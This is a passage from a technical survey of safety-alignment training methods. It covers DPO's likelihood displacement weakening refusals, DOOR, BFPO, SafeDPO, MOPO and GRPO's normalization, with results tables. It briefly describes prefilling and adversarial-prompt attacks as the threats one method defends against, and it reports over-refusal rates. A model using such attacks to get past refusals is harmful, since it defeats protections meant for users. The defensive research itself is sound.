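| MGDA-Decoupled, helpfulness loss twice the safety loss | (0.93, 0.52) | 2.79 | −0.41 |
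| RACO, equal weights, $\kappa=0.4$ | (0.68, 0.82) | 2.05 | 0.13 |

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\mathcal{L}_i$, where the gradient is zero. Fixed-weight training is meant to reach the same kind of point. As with the multiplier in Safe RLHF, the theory mostly describes a better way to reach such a point, although in a large network the path training takes can determine which of many such points it reaches.

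MGDA-Decoupled produced small gains. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested it on two small models, using GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with the best ones in the dataset. The net win rate (wins minus losses) rose by 2.3 points for a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters and by 4.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion. The closest competing method gained 4.1 points on the Qwen model. The four goals were helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, which are mostly compatible. The team expects larger gains where goals conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do, but did not test this.

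Chen and colleagues did test it on four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, each with about 4 billion parameters, using separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the *BeaverTails* prompts. They compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, a 2025 method that adjusts the weights during training. GPT-5.1 judged the answers and gave priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates between 53% and 77%. With equal weights, it won five and narrowly lost the other three.

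RACO's win rate fell as low as 43% when helpfulness had a weight of 0.2, where safety should count most. Chen and colleagues found that at this end of the curve, RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a lot more helpfulness, while its rivals did the reverse. Whether that is a good trade depends on which harmful answers reappeared. The win rate doesn't show this, because a slightly ruder reply and a working set of bomb instructions each count as one loss.

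## 2024 to 2026: why DPO can weaken refusals, and versions that use safety labels

The DPO loss doesn't guarantee that training on a preference pair will make the preferred response more common, although the variants described so far all assume that it will. In 2024, researchers found that DPO training aimed only at refusal could make a model refuse much less often. Other groups added safety labels or limits to preference training, which changes the responses that training favours but doesn't always remove this weakness.

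### How the preferred response can become less likely

DPO's loss for a pair depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, $\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratios are −5 for the preferred response and −9 for the rejected one. The gap is 4, so the loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start to $-\log\sigma(0.4)=0.51$. But the policy now gives the preferred response only $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of its original probability. Probabilities add to one, so other responses, which may not appear in the data, have become more likely.

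Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmful when the probability goes to responses with the opposite meaning rather than to rewordings of the preferred response. This can happen even with one prompt and one-token responses. In their simplest experiment, they prompted models to answer whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", some probability shifted to "No" and "Never".

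This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector $h$ and has a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. When the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ are single tokens, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. Whatever the two token vectors have in common cancels in this difference, so the step does nothing to preserve it.

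A toy example shows the effect. Suppose the first coordinate of each vector runs from negative to affirmative, and "No" is $(-1,1)$, "Never" is $(-2,1)$ and "Yes" is $(1,1)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(1,0)$. A small step in this direction lowers the score of "Never" twice as much as that of "No", which widens the gap between them as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's $h$ vectors over all positions in the preferred and rejected responses. Then

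$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. To test the score, the team used it to rank the pairs in a public dataset, then trained on groups of 512 pairs. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the outcome.

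### When training to refuse reduces refusals

The safety experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment* used unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most of these requests and had each write two responses to every prompt. They always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a separate reward model to break ties. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO, with refusal as the only goal.

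On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, because the models already refused so often. Like "No" and "Never", the two responses in such a pair share a meaning, so the direction that training uses to separate them contains little of the refusal they have in common. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so an odd preference in the reward model wasn't the cause. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

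This is awkward for developers who collect new pairs from the current policy and run DPO again. If a model already refuses most harmful requests, most new pairs will contain two refusals.

The team's main remedy is to choose pairs whose responses clearly differ. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again, so the remedy discards at least 85% of the data. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less than filtering did. DPO also worked without displacement on human-labeled responses from a varied set of models.

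### Separating refusal from suppression

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace a related weakness to the size of DPO's updates. Let $y_s$ be a safe refusal and $y_h$ a harmful response. The update for this pair has a weight of

$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\ell(y_s)-\ell(y_h)]\big)$$

which shrinks as the gap grows. With $\beta=0.1$ and log-ratios of −5 for the refusal and −45 for the harmful response, the weight is 0.018. Training on the pair has almost stopped, although the refusal is still at less than 1% of its original probability. DPO also puts no direct penalty on responses outside the pair, and a step that separates the two responses can make some of those more likely.

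Their method, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), replaces the comparison with two separate terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=-\log\pi_\theta\big(y_s\mid x,\,y_{h,<k}\big)-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\ell(y_h)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the refusal, and its weight stays constant however unlikely the harmful response has become. Here $y_{h,<k}$ denotes the opening tokens of the harmful response, cut off at a random point. The model therefore learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. This defends against prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

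The second term makes the harmful response less likely. Its weight is $2\sigma(\beta\,\ell(y_h))$, which starts at 1 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, falls to 0.24 when the log-ratio reaches −20. The falling weight slows the reduction, which matters because lowering the probability of harmful text without limit damages the whole model.

Constantly training a model to refuse would probably make it refuse harmless requests too, so Zhao and colleagues also fine-tune it on ordinary instructions. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens such as "Sorry" that mark the start of a refusal. It finds these tokens by comparing the reference model's token probabilities with those of a safety-trained model, which can itself be trained with DPO.

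In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, both versions made attacks succeed much less often, particularly prefilling attacks and attacks that add adversarial text to the prompt. The harmful responses for training came from a copy of the model fine-tuned to comply. The baselines included DPO with and without the harmful openings, which helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. Every pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful response, so these experiments show little about the near-identical refusals that caused the problems on SORRY-Bench.

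### Mixed results in Portuguese and Arabic

Two studies from 2026 tested DPO for safety in languages other than English. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make small Brazilian Portuguese models refuse harmful requests. The first used preference pairs from a public dataset, the second used pairs with responses the model wrote itself, and the third used about 28,000 pairs from other developers.

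By the end of the second attempt, which is the most informative, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful response in nearly all training pairs. But in free generation, it refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts. This tiny test is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%, but even that would be poor.

Likelihood displacement can't explain this failure, because the refusals had become more likely. Their average implicit reward was 0.85, which with $\beta=0.1$ means a log-ratio of 8.5, or about 4,900 times the original probability. But a particular long refusal can be so improbable at first that even this increase makes no visible difference. The harmful responses had an average log-ratio of about −1.8, so they kept roughly a sixth of their original probability, and there were many other ways to comply. Menezes and colleagues similarly point out that DPO's training accuracy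 compares two complete texts, whereas a model generating its own text may start complying at the first token.

Direct fine-tuning on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general instructions, worked much better. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. An earlier version with only about 11% general data had refused half of a smaller set of harmless prompts, so the mixture mattered. This comparison doesn't prove that DPO is weaker in general. The model has only 1.7 billion parameters and almost never refused before safety training, which is a hard starting point for a method that changes relative probabilities.

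In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models on refusals and helpful answers, chose a version of each that refused about 90% or more of harmful prompts, and then applied DPO. The DPO data had 10,000 harmful prompts, each with a refusal preferred to a harmful answer, and 10,000 harmless prompts, each with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal. Their test set contained 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. The table gives refusal rates for the four models with directly comparable results.

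| Model | Harmless prompts, before DPO | Harmless prompts, after DPO | Harmful prompts, before DPO | Harmful prompts, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% | 13.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% | 17.9% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% | 16.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

After DPO, the two Qwen models refused fewer harmful and harmless prompts, while Llama refused more of both. ALLaM's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 4 points, with almost no reduction in over-refusal. So for most of these models, DPO improved either safety or over-refusal, depending on the model, and worsened the other, without clearly improving the trade-off between them.

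Some of the variation may be due to chance. Two Llama runs used another version of the harmless pairs, in which both answers were helpful, and nominally differed only in the order of the training files. One refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and the other 74.8%. Because each order was tried only once and the software reshuffled the data anyway, Zbib and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of fragility and not as an effect of order.

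They also warn that a response without a refusal is not necessarily harmful. In a manual audit, 44 responses to harmful prompts contained no effective refusal. Of these, 25 were harmful, and the rest included confused answers, partial refusals and safe redirections.

### BFPO: a target gap for each kind of pair

Zhang and colleagues built bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO) on their ordering of responses, which runs from safe and helpful down to harmful and thorough. Each preference pair needs a helpfulness ranking, and each response needs a safety label from a person or a classifier.

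Let $y_1$ be the more helpful response and $y_2$ the less helpful one, and let $s$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BFPO}}=\left(\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)-\frac{1.5\,s_1-0.5\,s_2-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. The fraction is a target for the gap between the log-ratios. With the settings from the experiments, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\tau=0.01$, the targets are:

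| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 100 |
| Safe | Safe | 50 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −100 |

When the target is negative, training favours the less helpful response. MODPO changes only how strongly training favours the more helpful response, whereas BFPO reverses the preference when the more helpful response is unsafe. If both responses are unsafe, BFPO favours the less helpful one. The preference in that case comes entirely from $\alpha$, because setting $\alpha$ to zero would make the target zero.

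Zhang and colleagues prove that a version of this loss has the same solution as reinforcement learning with a reward that adds a constant to a safety score and to a helpfulness score, then multiplies the two. The proof assumes that the policy itself generates the pairs, but the experiments mostly used fixed public pairs. The loss still depends only on a gap, so the proof doesn't rule out likelihood displacement in practice. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO, a variant of DPO that also uses a squared loss on the gap.

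The main experiment trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. In the table, helpfulness is the score on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions. Harmlessness is the percentage of responses that a classifier judged harmless when the prompts were meant to provoke harmful ones.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.94 |
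| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91 |
| DPO, mixed data | 14.71 | 39.71 |
| IPO, mixed data | 13.15 | 89.76 |
| Reinforcement learning with several rewards | 10.83 | 64.88 |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.24 |

BFPO is nearly as safe as the model trained only on safety data and about three times as helpful. But IPO, which doesn't use BFPO's targets, achieves most of the same improvement over DPO on mixed data. The combined ranking adds about 5 points of harmlessness beyond IPO. The reinforcement learning baseline is weak because it used a public reward model that the team suspects couldn't distinguish the responses well.

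A second experiment gives stronger evidence for the safety labels. Zhang and colleagues started with Zephyr-7b-beta, a finished chat model, and trained it on 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful responses from it. BFPO raised harmlessness from 62.94% to 88.79%, compared with 74.39% for DPO and 72.82% for IPO, and also had the best helpfulness score. But the same classifier labelled the training responses and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned that classifier's quirks. AlpacaEval doesn't measure whether the model refused harmless requests that look dangerous.

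### SafeDPO: swap the pair or drop it

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of labels but changes the dataset more simply. It starts with response pairs ranked by helpfulness. The method keeps a pair as it is if the winner is safe, swaps the winner and loser if only the loser is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe.

Training then uses the DPO loss with an extra margin $\Delta$ on pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe response. After any swap, let $u$ be 1 for those pairs and 0 for pairs with two safe responses:

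$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big]-u\,\Delta\Big)$$

The margin keeps the updates large for longer. In ordinary DPO, a pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=10$, the values in the main experiment, the weight starts at almost 1 and doesn't fall to 0.5 until the gap reaches 100.

The team trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project and tested it on the project's held-out prompts. A public cost model classified 97.2% of SafeDPO's responses as harmless, compared with 38.6% for DPO trained on the helpfulness rankings and 76.8% for DPO trained on the harmlessness rankings. Discarding every pair whose preferred response was unsafe, without swapping any, reached only 50.5%. Removing those pairs isn't enough, because the model also needs to be trained on pairs in which the unsafe response is rejected.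 Across SafeDPO models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses were classified as harmless.

Kim and colleagues argue that the swapping matters more than the margin, since SafeDPO was already very safe with a margin of zero. But their ablation suggests the two are closer in importance. Adding the margin to DPO trained on the harmlessness rankings raised its share of harmless responses from 76.8% to 93.9% and its helpfulness score from 1.0 to 3.4, compared with a helpfulness score of 4.9 for SafeDPO.

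People rated SafeDPO and Safe RLHF almost the same. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. They rated only 200 responses from each method, so the difference in safety is about two responses. SafeDPO matched the older method without using a reward model, a cost model or reinforcement learning.

SafeDPO was clearly more prone to over-refusal than Safe RLHF. On XSTest, it fully or partly refused 12.4% of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. On the 200 unsafe prompts, 100% of SafeDPO's responses were judged harmless, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO therefore gave 31 fewer harmful responses and refused 23 more harmless requests. That trade could suit a model that handles dangerous topics but not a general assistant. The comparison also depends on how strictly methods such as Safe RLHF limit average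 cost, since a stricter limit might have produced fewer harmful responses and more refusals.

### Does SafeDPO solve the original constrained problem?

Safe RLHF relaxed the requirement that no response may have a positive cost. Kim and colleagues claim that SafeDPO solves the strict version of the problem without a reward or cost model.

The first half of their argument holds up. They give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, which turns DPO's formula for the best policy into

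$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

The formula requires the reference model to have some minimum chance $\delta$ of writing a safe response to every prompt, which is a mild assumption because a refusal is nearly always possible. The proof avoids working with infinity directly by subtracting a finite penalty from the rewards of unsafe responses and letting it grow. The penalty doesn't have to be enormous. If rewards span one point, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 1%, a penalty of about 2.15 keeps the chance of an unsafe response below 0.1% on every prompt.

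The step from this formula to a loss on a fixed dataset is weaker. A safe response should now beat an unsafe one with probability 1, but the Bradley-Terry model gives that probability only when the gap between their log-ratios is infinite. Real training stops at a finite gap, here after three passes through the data. The proof that the margin doesn't change the solution also assumes an infinite gap. At finite gaps the margin does matter, and the team found that a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

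Pairs with two unsafe responses cause another difficulty, because subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity is undefined. The proof leaves these pairs out on the grounds that the best policy would never write either response, but the trained policy may well write them. If a prompt appears only with unsafe responses, training does nothing directly to make any of them less likely. These may be the prompts on which the starting model is most dangerous, and pairs of two unsafe responses can be common, as they were in Llama 2's safety data. With unlimited data, every unsafe response would eventually appear beside a safe one and be rejected in favor of it, but with 27,000 pairs the method depends on the policy generalizing.

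SafeDPO works without a cost model, but only because people have already labelled each response as safe or unsafe. A cost model extends such labels to new responses during training, so it can detect new kinds of harmful responses that the policy starts to produce. SafeDPO never samples from the policy, and its yes-or-no labels don't separate minor harms from severe ones.

The claim therefore holds for an ideal solution with correct labels and complete data, but not for the trained model. Human judges found about one in 18 of its responses unsafe, although GPT-4 had rated the model 100% harmless.

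### MOPO: lower bounds on the secondary goals

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) again uses limits on averages, but without reinforcement learning. Its method, MOPO, maximizes one primary goal and sets a minimum for each of the others. It needs preference labels for every goal but no numerical reward for individual responses.

Let $p(y\succ y')$ be the probability that people prefer response $y$ to $y'$ on the primary goal, and $q_k(y\succ y')$ the same for secondary goal $k$. The policy writes $y$, and $y'$ comes from the model that produced the dataset. MOPO solves

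$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[q_k(y\succ y')\big]\ge b_k$$

As in Safe RLHF, a Lagrange multiplier enforces each limit, with $\lambda_k$ for minimum $b_k$. For given multipliers, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a weight

$$\rho(y)\propto\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\Big[p(y\succ y')+\sum_k\lambda_k\,q_k(y\succ y')\Big]\right)$$

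Suppose one response wins 60% of comparisons on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness, and another wins 40% and 80%. With $\tau=0.1$ and a multiplier of zero, the first response gets 7.4 times the weight of the second. With a multiplier of 1, the second gets about 55 times the weight of the first.

The policy then learns by weighted imitation, minimizing $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)]$. Because all the weights are positive, training raises the probability of good responses directly instead of widening the gap between good and bad responses. This should make MOPO less prone to likelihood displacement than DPO, but it also limits the policy to imitating good responses already in the data.

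Estimates of $q_k$ from a finite dataset can be too high, so a policy could appear to meet a minimum that it misses. Agnihotri and colleagues guard against this by reweighting the data to make the policy look as bad as possible on each secondary goal, within a fixed KL distance of the reference model. They then require this pessimistic estimate to meet the minimum.

The practical version also weakens the guarantee by regularly resetting the minimum to a fraction of what an earlier policy achieved, since a suitable minimum is hard to know in advance. With a fraction of 0.9, a policy that scores 0.60 on harmlessness has a minimum of 0.54. If its score falls to 0.54, the next minimum is about 0.49. The rule slows a decline in safety but doesn't limit how far safety can fall. Even a fixed minimum would be relative, because the score measures how often the policy's responses beat those in the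 dataset, which is easy if the dataset's responses are harmful.

The team compared MOPO with MODPO, with DPO trained on pairs where the goals agree, and with two methods that let users choose the trade-off when they use the model: Rewards-in-Context (RiC) and PARM. Public reward models scored the results. On Zephyr-7b-beta, with helpfulness as the primary goal, MOPO scored 0.53 on helpfulness and 0.51 on harmlessness. PARM scored 0.45 and 0.48, and MODPO scored 0.35 and 0.33. On a Mistral model, PARM scored slightly higher than MOPO on helpfulness and level with it on harmlessness. With humour added as a third goal, MOPO scored highest on helpfulness and humour but scored 0.17 on harmlessness, compared with 0.23 for PARM.

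These MOPO results are average scores from reward models, so they don't show how often a model gave harmful help or refused a harmless request. That makes the safety evidence for MOPO weaker than the evidence for SafeDPO, even though setting a minimum for each goal gives developers a more flexible way to express what they want.

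## 2024 to early 2025: how GRPO works and what it optimizes

Unlike DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) learns from responses that the policy generates during training, and it needs less memory than PPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics. The model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Their company, DeepSeek, then used GRPO to train the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the success of those models made the method popular.

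### One training step

A step starts with a prompt $x$ and a frozen copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which writes a group of $G$ responses. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64, and the R1 team used 16. A reward model, a judge model or a simple rule then gives each response a score $r_i$. The advantage of a response is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

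$$\mu=\frac{r_1+\dots+r_G}{G},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{(r_1-\mu)^2+\dots+(r_G-\mu)^2}{G}},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Token $t$ of response $i$ then contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\big(u_{i,t}-\log u_{i,t}-1\big)$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $u_{i,t}$ is its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. GRPO adds up these contributions within each response, divides the sum by the response's length in tokens, and averages the results over the group. The policy learns by maximizing that average.

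The part with the minimum is PPO's clipped objective. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so every ratio was 1 and the clipping had no effect. The R1 team split each large batch into 16 smaller ones, which lets clipping take effect, but in the first stage of training R1 they set $\epsilon$ to 10, far looser than PPO's usual 0.2. They warn that a low $\epsilon$ blocks updates for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

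The last part of GRPO's objective is the KL penalty. For a single token, the penalty is 0.31 when the reference model's probability is twice the policy's, and 0.19 when it is half. PPO usually subtracts its KL penalty from the reward. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

### Swapping the value function for more samples

PPO's value function is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO replaces it with the group's average reward, which removes one of the four models that PPO keeps in memory and the compute needed to train it. GRPO also avoids a difficult prediction problem, because the value function has to predict the final reward from a partly written response and usually has only one score per response to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this is even harder for long reasoning, where a model may later revise or contradict what it has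 written.

There is less evidence that GRPO produces better models than a well-tuned PPO. The R1 team compared the two on mathematics and found that PPO did considerably worse when its $\lambda$ setting had the usual value of 0.95, but nearly matched GRPO when $\lambda$ was 1. At that value, PPO's advantage is the final reward minus the value function's prediction, which is the closest PPO comes to GRPO's calculation.

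GRPO requires more sampling. Each training step for R1-Zero, the first of the R1 models, used 32 questions and 512 responses, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens for most of the run. In safety training, a judge or reward model often has to evaluate every response as well. Some of this computation can be avoided. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) describes a method that samples a full group but trains on only part of it, and the method came within 1% of GRPO's best performance 1.7 to 3 times as fast. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), another team found that groups of two responses matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks.

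Such small groups can easily miss the behavior that matters when it is rare. If a policy answers a prompt safely 5% of the time, a group of two has a 90% chance of containing no safe response, and a group of eight has a 66% chance. When all the responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from them.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

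Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a harmful prompt, and a judge gives each safe response a reward of 1 and each unsafe one a reward of 0. If three responses are safe, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375\times0.625}=0.484$. Each safe response then has an advantage of $0.625/0.484=+1.29$, and each unsafe one has an advantage of $-0.375/0.484=-0.77$. If only one response is safe, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the safe response has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. These figures use the population standard deviation, as in the formula above. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root would make the advantages about 6% smaller.

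The size of the whole update depends on all eight responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with rewards of 0 and 1, and leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's update for one prompt is

$$\sigma\,\big(\bar{s}_{\text{safe}}-\bar{s}_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the responses of each kind more likely. Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$.

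| Safe responses out of eight | Advantage if safe | Advantage if unsafe | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The update for a whole prompt is largest when the group is evenly split between safe and unsafe responses. Dividing by the standard deviation only narrows the difference between prompts. A prompt with one safe response gets 68% of the multiplier of a prompt with three, compared with 47% without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the formula as strongest on prompts where nearly all responses get the same result, but this is true only of the update for the single rare response.

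Extra weight on lopsided groups could help with safety, because they include prompts on which the model is nearly always unsafe and prompts on which it fails only occasionally. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of training on 6,000 prompts, the average success rate on the quarter that started out hardest reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated policy had only one parameter per prompt, and some of the gap may come from larger steps, since $\sigma$ is always at least twice $\sigma^2$.

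The division also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If all eight responses are unsafe and the judge labels one safe, that response gets an advantage of +2.65.

Graded scores are also a problem, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes their scale. If seven refusals score 0.90 for safety and an eighth scores 0.91, the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, the same as if one response had been safe and seven dangerous. A difference that may be pure noise in the reward model therefore produces an equally strong update. This resembles the problem that Razin and colleagues found in DPO, where training on pairs of similar refusals made models refuse less often.

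### Dr. GRPO removes two divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this reweighting of prompts a difficulty bias. They derived the gradient of the expected reward and found that the standard deviation does not appear in it, so their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), uses $r_i-\mu$ as the advantage. Subtracting the average $\mu$ is harmless because, apart from a constant factor, it is the same as comparing each response with the average of the others.

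The two versions therefore optimize slightly different objectives. Let $p$ be the chance of a safe response to a prompt. With large groups and rewards of 0 and 1, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of $p$ over prompts, while GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Under GRPO's objective, raising $p$ from 5% to 10% on one prompt counts nearly twice as much as raising it from 50% to 55% on another. A developer who cares most about the worst prompts might prefer this weighting, but it would be better to choose it deliberately than to get it as a side effect of normalization.

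Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. With that division, an advantage of −0.77 penalizes each token in a 100-token response ten times as much as each token in a 1,000-token response. Long bad responses therefore get a weaker penalty per token, and short good ones get a stronger reward. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues found that this encouraged long wrong answers. In safety training, the same bias would favor a one-line refusal over a longer one that explains the danger and offers an alternative. It would also penalize each token of a long, detailed harmful answer less than each token of a brief one.

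Experiments with Dr. GRPO support its correction for length better than its correction for difficulty. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it made incorrect answers much shorter while maintaining accuracy, but it changed both divisions at once. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small test on a 1-billion-parameter model, in which Dr. GRPO's accuracy was 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO's average gain was smaller than the difference between its two runs. Both studies used mathematics problems, so the effects on refusals are still only predicted from the formula.

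Liu and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty. They argued that a rule for checking answers stays accurate however far the policy moves from the reference model. This reasoning doesn't apply to most safety training, where the reward comes from a learned model that may fail on unfamiliar text.

### Where training would settle

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) give a fuller account of GRPO's goal in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* They look for stationary policies, which GRPO would leave unchanged because the best new policy is the same as the old one. They treat each response as a single choice, which leaves out the division by length, and let the policy be any probability distribution over responses that the reference model could write. They also ignore clipping, which is reasonable if each update is small enough to keep the ratios within the allowed range.

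In a group of two responses with different rewards, the better response always has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 give the same result as 0.51 and 0.50. With groups of this size, GRPO learns only from which response scored higher, much as DPO learns only from which response was preferred. If there are no ties, GRPO with such groups maximizes the chance that a response from the new policy beats one from the old policy.

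With very large groups, the reward part of the objective becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[r(x,y)]}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}$$

This is expected reward divided by the spread of rewards under the old policy, $\sigma_{\text{old}}$. That spread is fixed during the update, so the objective doesn't favor a new policy for having more uniform rewards. The division changes the balance between reward and the KL penalty. As a policy settles on one kind of response, $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ shrinks, which makes the reward term larger relative to the penalty.

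Shao and colleagues meant GRPO's penalty to estimate $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the usual penalty in RLHF, and its average value is correct when the responses come from the current policy. But its gradient differs from that of this KL divergence, because GRPO's calculation leaves out how changing the policy changes which responses it writes. Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient GRPO computes is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's.

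This changes the form of the final policy. Let $\bar{A}(y)$ be the average advantage of response $y$ when the policy writes the rest of the group. Since the advantages in a group add up to zero, the stationary condition simplifies to

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-\bar{A}(y)/\beta}$$

RLHF instead multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and normalizes the result. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability of a bad response falls exponentially under RLHF, much faster than under GRPO.

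Suppose a prompt has one safe answer with a reward of 1 and one harmful answer with a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each half the time. The table shows the probability of the harmful answer after training, calculated from Vojnovic and Yun's formulas and from RLHF's.

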